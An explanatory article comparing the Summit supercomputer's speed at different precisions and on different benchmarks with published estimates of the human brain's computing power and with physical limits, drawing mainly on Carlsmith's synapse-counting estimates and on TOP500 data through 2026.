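# Comparing the Summit supercomputer with the human brain and with the physical limits of computation

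## What is being compared, and in what units

Summit was a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. When the laboratory unveiled it on 8 June 2018, it was the fastest computer in the world, with a peak speed of 200 petaflops, or 2 × 10^17 arithmetic operations per second. Scientists had been guessing at the computing power of the human brain since at least the 1950s, and Summit's speed was within the range of their guesses. So people asked whether a machine had caught up with the brain, at least in raw capacity.

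PC Gamer's *ORNL's Summit is the most powerful supercomputer in the world* is a fair sample of how the claim circulated. The article put the brain "somewhere in the 250-1000 petaflops range", gave no source, and joked that Skynet (the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films) was now online. It compared the brain's range with 1.88 exaops, or 1,880 petaflops, a speed that researchers had reached on Summit with less precise arithmetic. Summit's standard figure of 200 petaflops falls just short of the bottom of the range. The article therefore supports either answer to whether Summit is faster than the brain, depending on which Summit figure is used, even if its brain estimate is accepted.

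According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL and partners celebrate the world's newest and smartest supercomputer*, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said at the launch that Summit could simulate a human brain, with 30 million instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons. The product is 3 × 10^18 per second, very close to the 3.3 × 10^18 that NVIDIA (2018) advertised as Summit's top speed for low-precision work. The 30 million therefore seems to come from dividing Summit's top speed by the number of neurons, which gives the computing power available for each one. The comparison also depends on how many instructions per second a neuron needs, and this calculation doesn't establish that.

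*Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, credits the brain with the equivalent of an exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops. *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power* (Spalding, 2026) says a brain can outperform just about any computer. If NIST's figure is right, at least one computer had overtaken the brain in raw arithmetic by 2023, when *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) gave the speed of Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, as 1.685 exaflops.

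### Operations, precision and rates

Computers store most fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation in which a fixed number of significant digits is multiplied by a base raised to some power. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of such numbers. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act uses a slightly wider definition that also counts assigning a floating-point value, but the difference hardly matters for the comparisons here.

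FLOP counts floating-point operations, and FLOP/s measures how many are done per second. A petaflops is 10^15 FLOP/s, and an exaflops is 10^18 FLOP/s. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Summit by the Numbers* (2018), if everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, they would need 305 days to do what Summit did in one second. Brain estimates differ by so many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) that two figures within a factor of two or three of each other count as agreement.

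Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Scientific supercomputing conventionally uses 64 bits, or double precision, which gives about 16 significant decimal digits; 16 bits give about three. Long physical simulations often need the extra digits because rounding errors can accumulate over billions of steps. Neural networks mostly don't need them. A chip can do many more operations per second on short numbers than on long ones, so a machine's speed depends on the precision used. NVIDIA listed Summit at 200 petaflops in double precision and at 3.3 exaops, about 16 times as many operations per second, at lower precision on its tensor cores, which are circuits designed for the matrix arithmetic used in machine learning.

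Training an AI system also differs from running it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, gives the example of ResNet-152, a neural network that labels photographs. It uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but it took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. At peak speed, Summit could have done all of that training computation in 50 seconds. Training takes more computation because it consists of running the system again and again while adjusting it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, for example, trained on about five million games.

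A brain estimate in FLOP/s is a rate. Comparing it with the total compute used to train an AI system requires multiplying it by a length of time, and it isn't obvious which length to use. A commenter on the LessWrong post *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* proposes about a billion seconds, or 31 years, because they see learning within a lifetime as the right analogue of training. A rate of 10^15 FLOP/s then gives a training total of 10^24 FLOP. The commenter was replying to the idea that evolution did the brain's training, which would make the total vastly larger.

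### The brain in numbers

The usual count of neurons, the brain's main signalling cells, is 86 billion. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports a further 84 billion cells of other kinds, and places only 16 billion of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the 86 billion figure comes from four male brains, and that a later study of five elderly women, using the same technique, found an average of 67 billion. He thinks the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. That uncertainty is a problem for anatomy, but it matters little for estimates of computing power, which differ by factors of thousands and millions.

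The number of synapses, the junctions between neurons, matters more because most estimates start from it, and it is much less certain. *The quantum mitochondrion and optimal health* collects estimates of about 7,000 synapses per neuron in the neocortex and 1.5 × 10^14 in the whole cortex, and concludes that the brain contains at least 10^14 to 10^15. Any estimate that multiplies by the number of synapses therefore has the same tenfold uncertainty.

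The same article cites evidence that a synapse may have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, which corresponds to 4.7 bits. A 64-bit number seems far more precise than synaptic strength requires, so Summit's low-precision speed may be the fairer one to compare with a brain. This is only a weak reason, because a simulation would also have to track other quantities, some of which might need finer resolution.

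Many of the estimates depend on counting what happens at synapses, the junctions between neurons. A neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of ions (charged atoms) different inside and outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane. If incoming signals push the voltage past a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to its terminals, where the axon meets other neurons.

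A gap about 20 nanometres wide separates the two cells, according to *Approaches and Limitations in the Investigation of Synaptic Transmission and Plasticity*. The spike opens calcium channels in the terminal but, at a typical synapse, does not cross the gap. Calcium flows in and triggers small sacs to merge with the membrane and release neurotransmitter molecules into the gap. *A theory of synaptic transmission* puts both the delay before the merger and the merger itself at under a millisecond. The molecules drift across and bind to receptors on the receiving neuron, ion channels there open, and the neuron's voltage moves slightly up or down. Modellers often represent the expected size of that movement with a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the history of activity at the synapse, which is a large part of how brains are thought to learn.

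Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse". The name is slightly misleading, because the spike often releases no transmitter. *Presynaptic endoplasmic reticulum regulates short-term plasticity in hippocampal synapses* describes a computer model of synapses in one region of the brain, in which an arriving spike has only a 10 to 20% chance of releasing any. Neurons also signal in other ways. Some release chemicals that affect whole groups of cells, and some have direct electrical connections. The experts disagree about how much of this an estimate has to include.

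The last basic figure is power. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, gives the usual figure of 20 watts for the brain, and notes that it makes up 2% of the body's weight and 20% of its metabolic load. Stiefel and Coggan use 12 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives a range of 15 to 25. Summit drew 13 megawatts, or 650,000 times the usual 20 watts. The brain's low power is also evidence about its computation, because thermodynamics sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

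### Why the brain has no FLOP/s rating

None of those events is a floating-point operation, because a synapse does not hold a number with digits and an exponent, and no part of a neuron multiplies such numbers. Summit's 200 petaflops describes operations its circuits perform, whereas any FLOP/s figure for the brain depends on someone picking a feature of the brain, deciding how much arithmetic should represent it, and multiplying. If one author counts a single FLOP for each spike through a synapse and another counts a hundred, their totals differ by a factor of 100, even if they agree on all the biology.

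Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, use a model to arrive at 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s. They simulated clusters of digital neurons on the surface of a sphere, estimated how much information such a cluster could process in one cycle of its activity, and extended the result to the whole brain. The three significant digits come from the model, so a reader who doubts that the brain works like a collection of these spheres has no reason to accept the figure, even to one digit. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* presents its figure of at least 10^17 FLOP/s more cautiously, as the result of "one definition", and warns against taking the analogy with digital computers literally.

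Stiefel and Coggan call a FLOP/s rating for a nervous system "at worst a mismeasurement or simply not comparable". They are right about the rating, but this does not rule out every comparison, as an analogy from Carlsmith helps to show. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge, and the only bridge anyone can study is made of steel. There is no definite number of bricks to which the steel bridge is "equivalent" until someone says what the equivalence is for. But the town can still ask how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job, and the steel bridge provides useful evidence about that.

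For the brain, the "job" is a set of tasks, each with specified inputs and outputs. One of Carlsmith's examples is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, produce code that solves it. Another is to review a paper submitted to *Nature*, within a week, as well as an average peer reviewer would. The question is how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any task of this kind that a human brain can do. Consciousness matters only so far as it affects the outputs. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory, can move data around fast enough, and has the right software, which may be very hard to create. Even if a given number of FLOP/s is enough, far fewer might also be enough.

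### Three questions on one scale

Talk of a machine "matching the brain" often confuses three questions. The first is what a particular machine can do, which engineers can settle by counting circuits and timing test programs. The second is how much computation would be enough to do what a brain does, for which there are only estimates. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts less than a 10% chance on more than 10^21 FLOP/s being necessary.

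The last comparison is with the limit that the laws of physics set on any computing device. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd calculates that one kilogram of matter could perform at most 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second, assuming all the energy in its mass goes into computing. He says explicitly that such a device may never be built.

| Question | Example | Operations per second | Unit |
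|---|---|---|---|
| How much would suffice for the brain's tasks? | Carlsmith's estimate | 10^15 | FLOP |
| What can a machine do? | Summit, peak, 64-bit | 2 × 10^17 | FLOP |
| What does physics permit? | Lloyd's limit for one kilogram | 5.4 × 10^50 | elementary logical operation |

The units in the last column do not match. Lloyd counts steps such as flipping a single bit, and one FLOP takes a great many of those. The mismatch is too small to matter here, because Summit is 33 orders of magnitude below the limit. If a FLOP needed ten thousand logical operations, the gap would shrink by four orders of magnitude. Comparing Summit with the limit kilogram for kilogram would widen it by more than five, because Summit weighed over 340 tons.

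The units matter a good deal more when comparing Summit with the brain estimate. Summit's speed in 64-bit arithmetic is 200 times the estimate, and switching to its tensor cores increases that ratio by a factor of 16. Carlsmith's uncertainty about the brain is larger than either factor. He thinks the brain's tasks are unlikely to require more than 10^21 FLOP/s, and at that level Summit would be too slow by a factor of 5,000.

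## How Summit's 200 petaflops was calculated and measured

Engineers calculated Summit's peak speed of 200 petaflops by multiplying figures from its chips' specifications, including the number of arithmetic circuits and the clock speed. The calculation assumes that every circuit does useful work on every clock cycle. Real programs run slower because the circuits spend part of their time waiting for data. Summit's best result on the standard speed test was 148.6 petaflops, and it reached less than 3 petaflops on a test that depends more on memory.

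### The peak, chip by chip

Summit consisted of 4,608 nodes, each a computer with its own memory and a network link to the others. Each node had two IBM POWER9 processors and six NVIDIA V100 graphics processors (GPUs). The POWER9s were general-purpose chips that ran the operating system and coordinated the work. The GPUs did nearly all of the calculating, because a GPU can do the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. In total, Summit had 9,216 POWER9s and 27,648 GPUs.

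According to the *Summit User Guide* from the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which ran Summit, the V100 chip has 80 blocks with 32 circuits each for 64-bit arithmetic, or 2,560 circuits. In one clock tick, a circuit can multiply two numbers and add a third, which counts as two operations, so the chip can do 5,120 operations per tick. The guide's peak of 7.8 teraflops (7.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s) implies a clock of about 1.5 billion ticks per second. Each POWER9 adds much less, 0.54 teraflops according to WikiChip Fuse's *ORNL's 200-petaFLOPS Summit Supercomputer Has Arrived, To Become World's Fastest*.

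Six GPUs and two POWER9s then provide 47.9 teraflops per node, or about 221 petaflops across 4,608 nodes, which is more than the official figure. NVIDIA's *Introducing the World's Most Powerful Supercomputer* gives a higher figure of 49 teraflops per node, which PC Gamer multiplied by 4,608 to get 226 petaflops. The chip specifications don't account for about one of NVIDIA's 49 teraflops.

The 200-petaflop figure depends much more on how the GPUs were rated than on the omission of the POWER9s, which removes only 5 petaflops. Buddy Bland, OLCF's programme director, told WikiChip Fuse that the laboratory counted only the GPUs because programs with heavy arithmetic run mostly on them. Papatheodore (2018), in *Summit System Overview*, a set of OLCF slides from the week before the launch, put each GPU at 7 teraflops and warned that the chip's advertised peak numbers were "not representative of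 Summit's Volta" (Volta is the V100's design family). A slower clock most likely explains the lower rating, since GPUs slow down under heavy load to limit power and heat.

| Rating of each GPU | POWER9s included? | Teraflops per node | Petaflops, 4,608 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 teraflops | No | 42.0 | 193.5 |
| 7 teraflops | Yes | 43.1 | 198.5 |
| 7.8 teraflops | No | 46.8 | 215.7 |
| 7.8 teraflops | Yes | 47.9 | 220.6 |
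| NVIDIA's figure for a whole node | Yes | 49.0 | 225.8 |

The 200 probably comes from the second row, despite what Bland said. Oak Ridge used 4,356 of Summit's nodes for its first official speed test, and The Next Platform puts their combined peak at 187.7 petaflops. That is 43.1 teraflops per node, which matches six GPUs at 7 teraflops each plus the two POWER9s. The Next Platform scales the peak up to 198.5 petaflops for the full machine and calls this "close enough to 200 petaflops". The same article says that Summit needed 35% more nodes than its planners had expected in 2014, because both kinds of chip were slower at 64-bit arithmetic than they had hoped.

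These figures all lie within 17% of one another, so which one is right doesn't matter for a comparison with the brain.

### Two speed tests, fifty times apart

TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by their speed on High Performance Linpack. This program solves a dense system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, meaning that every equation involves every unknown. Linpack uses the elimination method taught in schools. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove an unknown, repeats this until one unknown remains, and then works backwards to find the rest. This takes about 2*n*³/3 operations, and the score is that number divided by the running time. With ten million unknowns, that is 6.7 × 10^20 operations, which would have taken Summit about 75 minutes at its record speed.

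Oak Ridge Today's *ORNL's Summit remains world's most powerful supercomputer* (2019) lists three results: 122.3 petaflops in June 2018, 143.5 six months later and 148.6 in June 2019. The first run left 252 nodes idle. Using them accounts for about 6 percentage points of the 22% improvement between the first and last results, and the rest came from higher performance per node. The final score was 74% of the official peak.

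Linpack gets this close to peak because it does so much arithmetic on so little data. A system of *n* equations has about *n*² numbers and needs about *n*³ operations, so a chip can use each block of numbers it fetches from memory many times before it needs the next. Much scientific software can't reuse data this way. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Heroux and Dongarra (2013) called Linpack, whose original version Dongarra had helped write, "increasingly unreliable" as a guide to performance on many important applications. They proposed a second test, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG).

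HPCG also solves linear equations, but sparse ones, in which each equation involves only a few of the unknowns. Simulating heat flow produces such equations, for example, because the temperature at a point depends directly only on the temperatures at the points next to it. The program starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes through the data. In a typical step it fetches a number, does one multiplication and one addition with it, and moves on to the next.

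A V100 GPU can fetch 900 gigabytes per second from its memory. A 64-bit number takes up 8 bytes, so at most 112 billion numbers arrive each second. With two operations on each number, the GPU reaches 225 gigaflops, which is 3% of the 7 teraflops it could do if it didn't have to wait for data. All 27,648 GPUs together would reach about 6 petaflops. The actual speed would be lower, because the program also has to look up where each number belongs in the equations and exchange results between nodes.

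Summit scored 2.93 petaflops on the HPCG test, or 2% of its Linpack score, according to TOP500's *HPCG* (2019). That was still the highest HPCG score in the world. The same table shows that the two tests rank machines differently. Japan's K computer was 14 times slower than Summit on Linpack but only 5 times slower on HPCG. China's Sunway TaihuLight was nearly 9 times faster than the K computer on Linpack but slower on HPCG.

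Both scores measure Summit's speed, but on different kinds of work. Sandia National Laboratories' *HPCG Benchmark* presents the newer test as a complement to Linpack, whose pattern of work still resembles that of some important programs. Which score is more relevant to the brain depends on how a program that did the brain's job would work. If it mostly multiplied large blocks of numbers, as today's neural networks do, Linpack would be the better guide. If it fetched the strength of a synapse, used it once and went on to another synapse somewhere else in memory, Summit would run it at a small fraction of peak speed, and the machine's score for traversing graphs would also be relevant.

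### How lower precision produced an exaops

The 3.3 exaops in the launch publicity comes from the tensor cores. Each V100 has 640 of them. A tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third matrix. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs four multiplications and four additions, so one core does 128 operations per tick and 640 cores do 81,920. That is 16 times the 5,120 that the chip's 64-bit circuits can do. OLCF puts the speed at over 120 teraflops per GPU, and 27,648 GPUs at 120 teraflops each give 3.3 exaops. WikiChip Fuse used NVIDIA's rating of 125 teraflops and got 3.46 exaops.

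Short numbers make this possible because the size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so many small multipliers fit in the space of one large one. Short numbers also have a narrower range and less precision. A 16-bit number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits, and the largest value it can hold is 65,504. Tensor cores reduce both problems by adding up their products in 32 bits.

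The V100's tensor cores can only multiply and add matrices. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a V100 is only twice as fast as in 64-bit. Oak Ridge National Laboratory made a more modest claim than NVIDIA on one of its launch pages, saying that less precise calculation could quadruple Summit's performance "to exascale levels" for some AI applications. Four times 200 petaflops is 800 petaflops, somewhat below the 1,000 petaflops that count as exascale.

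*Summit Up and Running at Oak Ridge, Claims First Exascale Application* (Feldman, 2018) reports that a program searching genomes for patterns associated with particular medical conditions reached 1.88 exaops before the machine was complete. This was 57% of the finished machine's tensor-core peak, which is impressive for a working scientific program. Thomas Zacharia, the laboratory's director, called it the first time anyone had broken "the exascale barrier". That is true only if 16-bit operations count, because Summit's peak in 64-bit arithmetic was a fifth of an exaflops.

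The value of 16-bit operations relative to 64-bit ones can be estimated for solving linear equations, because programmers can combine the two. OLCF's guide describes a method that does most of the elimination on the tensor cores, which gives a rough solution. The program then checks at higher precision how far off the solution is, corrects it, and repeats until the answer is as accurate as an ordinary 64-bit one. This is three to four times faster than doing everything in 64 bits. On a version of Linpack that allows the method, The Next Platform reports an "effective" 445 petaflops for Summit, about three times its ordinary score. The score is called effective because it divides the number of operations the ordinary method would have needed by the time taken. For someone who needs a 64-bit answer to this problem, the tensor cores' 16-fold advantage therefore shrinks to about threefold. A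 neural network that works just as well with 16-bit numbers may keep much more of that advantage.

The table compares Summit's figures with NIST's estimate of one exaflop for the brain. That estimate is useful here only because it is a round number in the middle of the range.

| Measure of Summit | Precision | Petaflops or petaops | Share of a one-exaflop brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPCG | 64-bit | 2.93 | 0.003 |
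| Linpack | 64-bit | 148.6 | 0.15 |
| Peak | 64-bit | 200 | 0.2 |
| Linpack with mixed precision | 16-bit and higher | 445 (effective) | 0.45 |
| Genomics program | 16-bit, some 32-bit | 1,880 | 1.9 |
| Tensor-core peak | 16-bit, some 32-bit | 3,300 | 3.3 |

The two peak figures differ only in numerical precision and the circuits used for it, yet Summit equals a fifth of a brain by the lower figure and more than three brains by the higher. Across the whole table, the ratio of Summit's performance to the brain's varies by a factor of over a thousand, although the machine and the brain estimate stay the same.

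Newer machines have an even wider gap between their speeds at different precisions. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a new system at Oak Ridge, as capable of 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 exaflops in 8-bit and 40 exaflops in 4-bit. The 4-bit speed is about 126 times the 64-bit speed.

### Power and retirement

Summit's 13 megawatts was the maximum for the whole installation, including storage. The Next Platform estimated that the computing nodes and network accounted for 9.3 megawatts of it. *Summit Architecture Overview* (Papatheodore, 2019) lists an efficiency of 14.668 gigaflops per watt alongside a Linpack score of 144 petaflops and a power draw of 9.8 megawatts, so the efficiency figure comes from the late 2018 run. Dividing the later record of 148.6 petaflops by 13 megawatts gives only 11.4 gigaflops per watt,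 but this compares the speed of the computing nodes with the maximum power of the whole installation.

Summit achieved 14.668 gigaflops per watt, so each 64-bit operation used about 68 trillionths of a joule, many orders of magnitude more than the thermodynamic minimum for erasing a bit. Summit was still efficient for its time. The most efficient machine on the June 2019 list reached 15.1 gigaflops per watt, according to TOP500 (2019).

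Oak Ridge shut Summit down on 15 November 2024. OLCF's *HPSS Decommission and Kronos Availability* reports that Summit provided over 200 million node hours in almost six years of service, where a node hour is one node running for an hour. All 4,608 nodes running continuously for six years would have provided 242 million node hours.

### The machines of 2026

In November 2026 the fastest machine on the TOP500 list was LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen. It ran Linpack at 2.198 exaflops (TOP500, 2026), about 15 times as fast as Summit had. The top ten had not changed since June. The speeds and power figures below for the current leaders come from Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), and efficiency is speed divided by power.

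| Machine | Linpack, exaflops | Power, megawatts | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 29.7 | 61 |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63 |
| Summit, late 2018 | 0.144 | 9.8 | 15 |

Summit's record would now place it between 15th and 28th on the Top500. *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) lists Lux at 220.79 petaflops, and Tom's Hardware counts 27 machines with at least 100 petaflops.

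The ranking of the fastest supercomputers still depends on the measure used. Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* gives El Capitan a peak of 2.821 exaflops and LineShine 2.736, so a ranking by peak would reverse the first two places. LineShine has no GPUs or similar chips for low-precision work. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that it ran only 3.6 times faster on the mixed-precision version of Linpack than on the standard version, which put it fourth on that test. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranks LineShine first on HPCG as well, with 22 petaflops. That is just 1% of its Linpack score, because memory still lags behind arithmetic as it did in Summit's day.

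The largest AI clusters are mostly missing from the list. A machine appears only if someone runs Linpack on it and reports the result, and a company that trains neural networks has little reason to tie up its chips with a 64-bit test. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is an exception. The list also gained only 27 new systems in November 2026, the fewest since it began in 1993. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to AI companies buying up memory and other components.

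ITPro also cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures clusters by how many of NVIDIA's H100 chips would match them. Epoch tracks 96 large AI data centres with a combined capacity equal to 15.8 million H100s. The two largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together account for 2.12 million. These figures can't be converted into TOP500 rankings, because chips that match an H100 at AI work may be far slower in 64-bit arithmetic.

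An H100's peak is about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the two sites together would have a peak of roughly 2 × 10^21, more than 600 times Summit's tensor-core peak. On paper, that is above Carlsmith's upper figure of 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, which is about 300 times Summit's tensor-core peak.

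## Estimating the brain by counting signals at synapses

Most published estimates of the brain's computing power start from its synapses. The estimator multiplies the number of synapses by the average number of spikes that reach each one per second, and then by the number of arithmetic operations needed to represent the effect of one spike:

operations per second = synapses × average firing rate × operations per spike

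The estimate uses the firing rate because each spike travels down every branch of a neuron's axon. A neuron that fires once a second therefore sends about one spike per second to each synapse on its axon.

Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method because it starts from the brain's mechanisms rather than the tasks the brain performs. His own estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He assumes that processes inside a cell affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can then leave out most of the cell's chemistry, so his figures are far below the computation needed to simulate the brain molecule by molecule.

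### How many spikes arrive each second

Carlsmith uses 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. Synapses are hard to count more precisely because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, suggests a narrower range of 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14.

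Estimators disagree much more about the firing rate. Some neurons can fire over 100 times per second, and several older estimates used about that rate for every neuron. Recordings from living animals usually show averages between 0.01 and 10 spikes per second. Even these averages may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons and miss the ones that hardly ever fire. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

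The main argument for a low average firing rate is that the brain's energy supply limits it. After each spike, the neuron uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated how much energy a spike uses and how many spikes the human cortex could sustain. According to Carlsmith, Lennie arrived at an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds. Even when Lennie deliberately chose values that all understated the energy used, the average rose only to 0.94. Sustaining 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 per second would take more than the whole body uses.

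Lennie's argument limits only the average firing rate, so individual neurons can still fire very fast for a while if most of the others stay quiet. It also covers only the cortex and depends on his figure for the energy a spike uses. But he would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more for the cortex to have enough energy to average 10 spikes per second. The neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted tended to assume an average of 1 to 10 spikes per second. Carlsmith gives more weight to the energy argument and uses 0.1 to 1.

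Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 spikes through synapses per second, and multiplying the high ones gives 10^15. The brain may not have enough energy to sustain both high figures at once, since a spike that reaches more synapses should use more energy. However, in 2012 Martins and colleagues estimated rates separately for different types of neuron in different regions and arrived at 4.3 × 10^15, about four times Carlsmith's upper figure.

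### One to a hundred operations per spike

In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse takes one FLOP, which adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This requires no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Artificial neural networks multiply the weight by an input before adding it, but that input resembles a firing rate. A neuron needs several spikes to convey a rate, so this comparison suggests fewer than two FLOP per spike.

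The addition doesn't have to be very precise. The earlier estimate of synaptic strength was at least 4.7 bits, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch put the resolution of a neuron's voltage at 6 to 7 bits. Other researchers think some synapses may have as few as two distinguishable strengths, or one bit. Carlsmith guesses 8 bits would be enough, so each operation in his totals takes very little computation.

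Real synapses are more complicated than this model. After a spike arrives, ion channels in the receiving neuron open and close over many milliseconds, so the voltage rises and falls gradually instead of jumping. The shape of this curve can matter because the neuron may fire only if several inputs overlap in time. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs circuits modelled on biology, allowed 40 FLOP for the curve at each synapse. Synapses also release transmitter unreliably. A computer can imitate this with little computation by drawing a random number, unless the brain controls the randomness in some elaborate way. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considers whether it does an open question.

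Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves room for things he may have missed. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike and 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second, signalling at synapses requires 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

### The decision to fire

A computer also has to work out when each neuron fires, which may take about as much computation as handling the synapses. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second to catch the moment it fires, whereas a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives, about once a second or less.

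How much computation a model needs depends on how much of the neuron's behaviour it includes. The ReLU, a standard unit in artificial neural networks, needs the least computation. It adds up its inputs and returns the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The mathematician Eugene Izhikevich designed a two-equation model that reproduces many of the firing patterns seen in real neurons. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model, from the 1950s, uses differential equations to track the ion channels that produce a spike. In its basic form, it treats the whole neuron as one compartment with a single voltage. The table uses Carlsmith's computation figures for each model.

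| Model of the neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 120 | 0.1 milliseconds | 1.2 × 10^17 |

He thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary, partly because simpler models sometimes predict real neurons well. The neuroscientist Markus Meister reported in a 2016 talk that a simple model's predictions of how retinal cells would respond to a film had an 80% correlation with their actual responses. The cells' responses to repeated showings of the film had a correlation of only 85 to 90%, so the model had little room to improve.

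Other results are less encouraging. In one test on neurons in a dish, a simple model predicted 82% of the spikes in one cell type but only 60% in a pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex. Many such tests also inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any complicated processing in the dendrites.

Nobody has tested an estimate like Carlsmith's on a complete nervous system, even that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of the worm's neural connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions. Simulating 302 neurons with the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which any laptop can supply, so computing power isn't the obstacle. The lack of a working simulation doesn't show that Carlsmith's estimate is too low.

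The Hodgkin–Huxley figure is also based on recalculating every neuron 10,000 times per second. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on the project, thought a program could instead collect a neuron's inputs over a period and calculate all its spikes for that period at once. Sarpeshkar counted a millisecond of Hodgkin–Huxley computation only when a neuron fires. At one spike per second, this reduces the estimate a thousandfold, to about 10^14 FLOP/s.

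### Learning, and the total

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a summary of a longer work, estimates that firing decisions take 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The estimate for synapses is the same, so adding the two doubles the total, which matters little when the range spans four orders of magnitude.

The amount of computation needed for learning is less certain. A computer that learned as the brain does would have to calculate the changes in synaptic weights as well. Carlsmith argues that several models of learning would also fit within 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, partly because many of the changes are slow and a program could calculate them less often. Using 100 FLOP to update each of 10^15 synapses once a second would take 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of his range, while doing so every millisecond would take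 10^20 FLOP/s.

He adds nothing for the brain's other forms of signalling, though some may well be essential. He expects them to need less arithmetic than ordinary spikes because they are slower, less precisely targeted, less common or less clearly relevant to what the brain does.

The range of 10^13 to 10^17 therefore reflects a judgement about which details a model can leave out. Carlsmith thinks the reasons for going lower are stronger than those for going higher. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so modelling every one may be wasteful. Counting parts can also give too high an estimate. For example, counting every transistor switch in a chip as an operation would give a number far above the chip's actual FLOP/s.

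Carlsmith's sources may also have led him to a lower estimate. He trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts, and he acknowledges that the way he found them plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

### Why the older estimates differ

People have used the same formula for decades. Early estimates came from Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist best known for his work in cryptography, and Carver Mead, a pioneer of chip design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark later published their own. The table shows the inputs to each estimate, as Carlsmith reports them. The last column keeps each estimate's operations per spike but replaces the other inputs with a common figure of 10^14 spikes through synapses per second, the middle of Carlsmith's range.

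| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Published total | Total with 10^14 spikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 10^17 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^14 |
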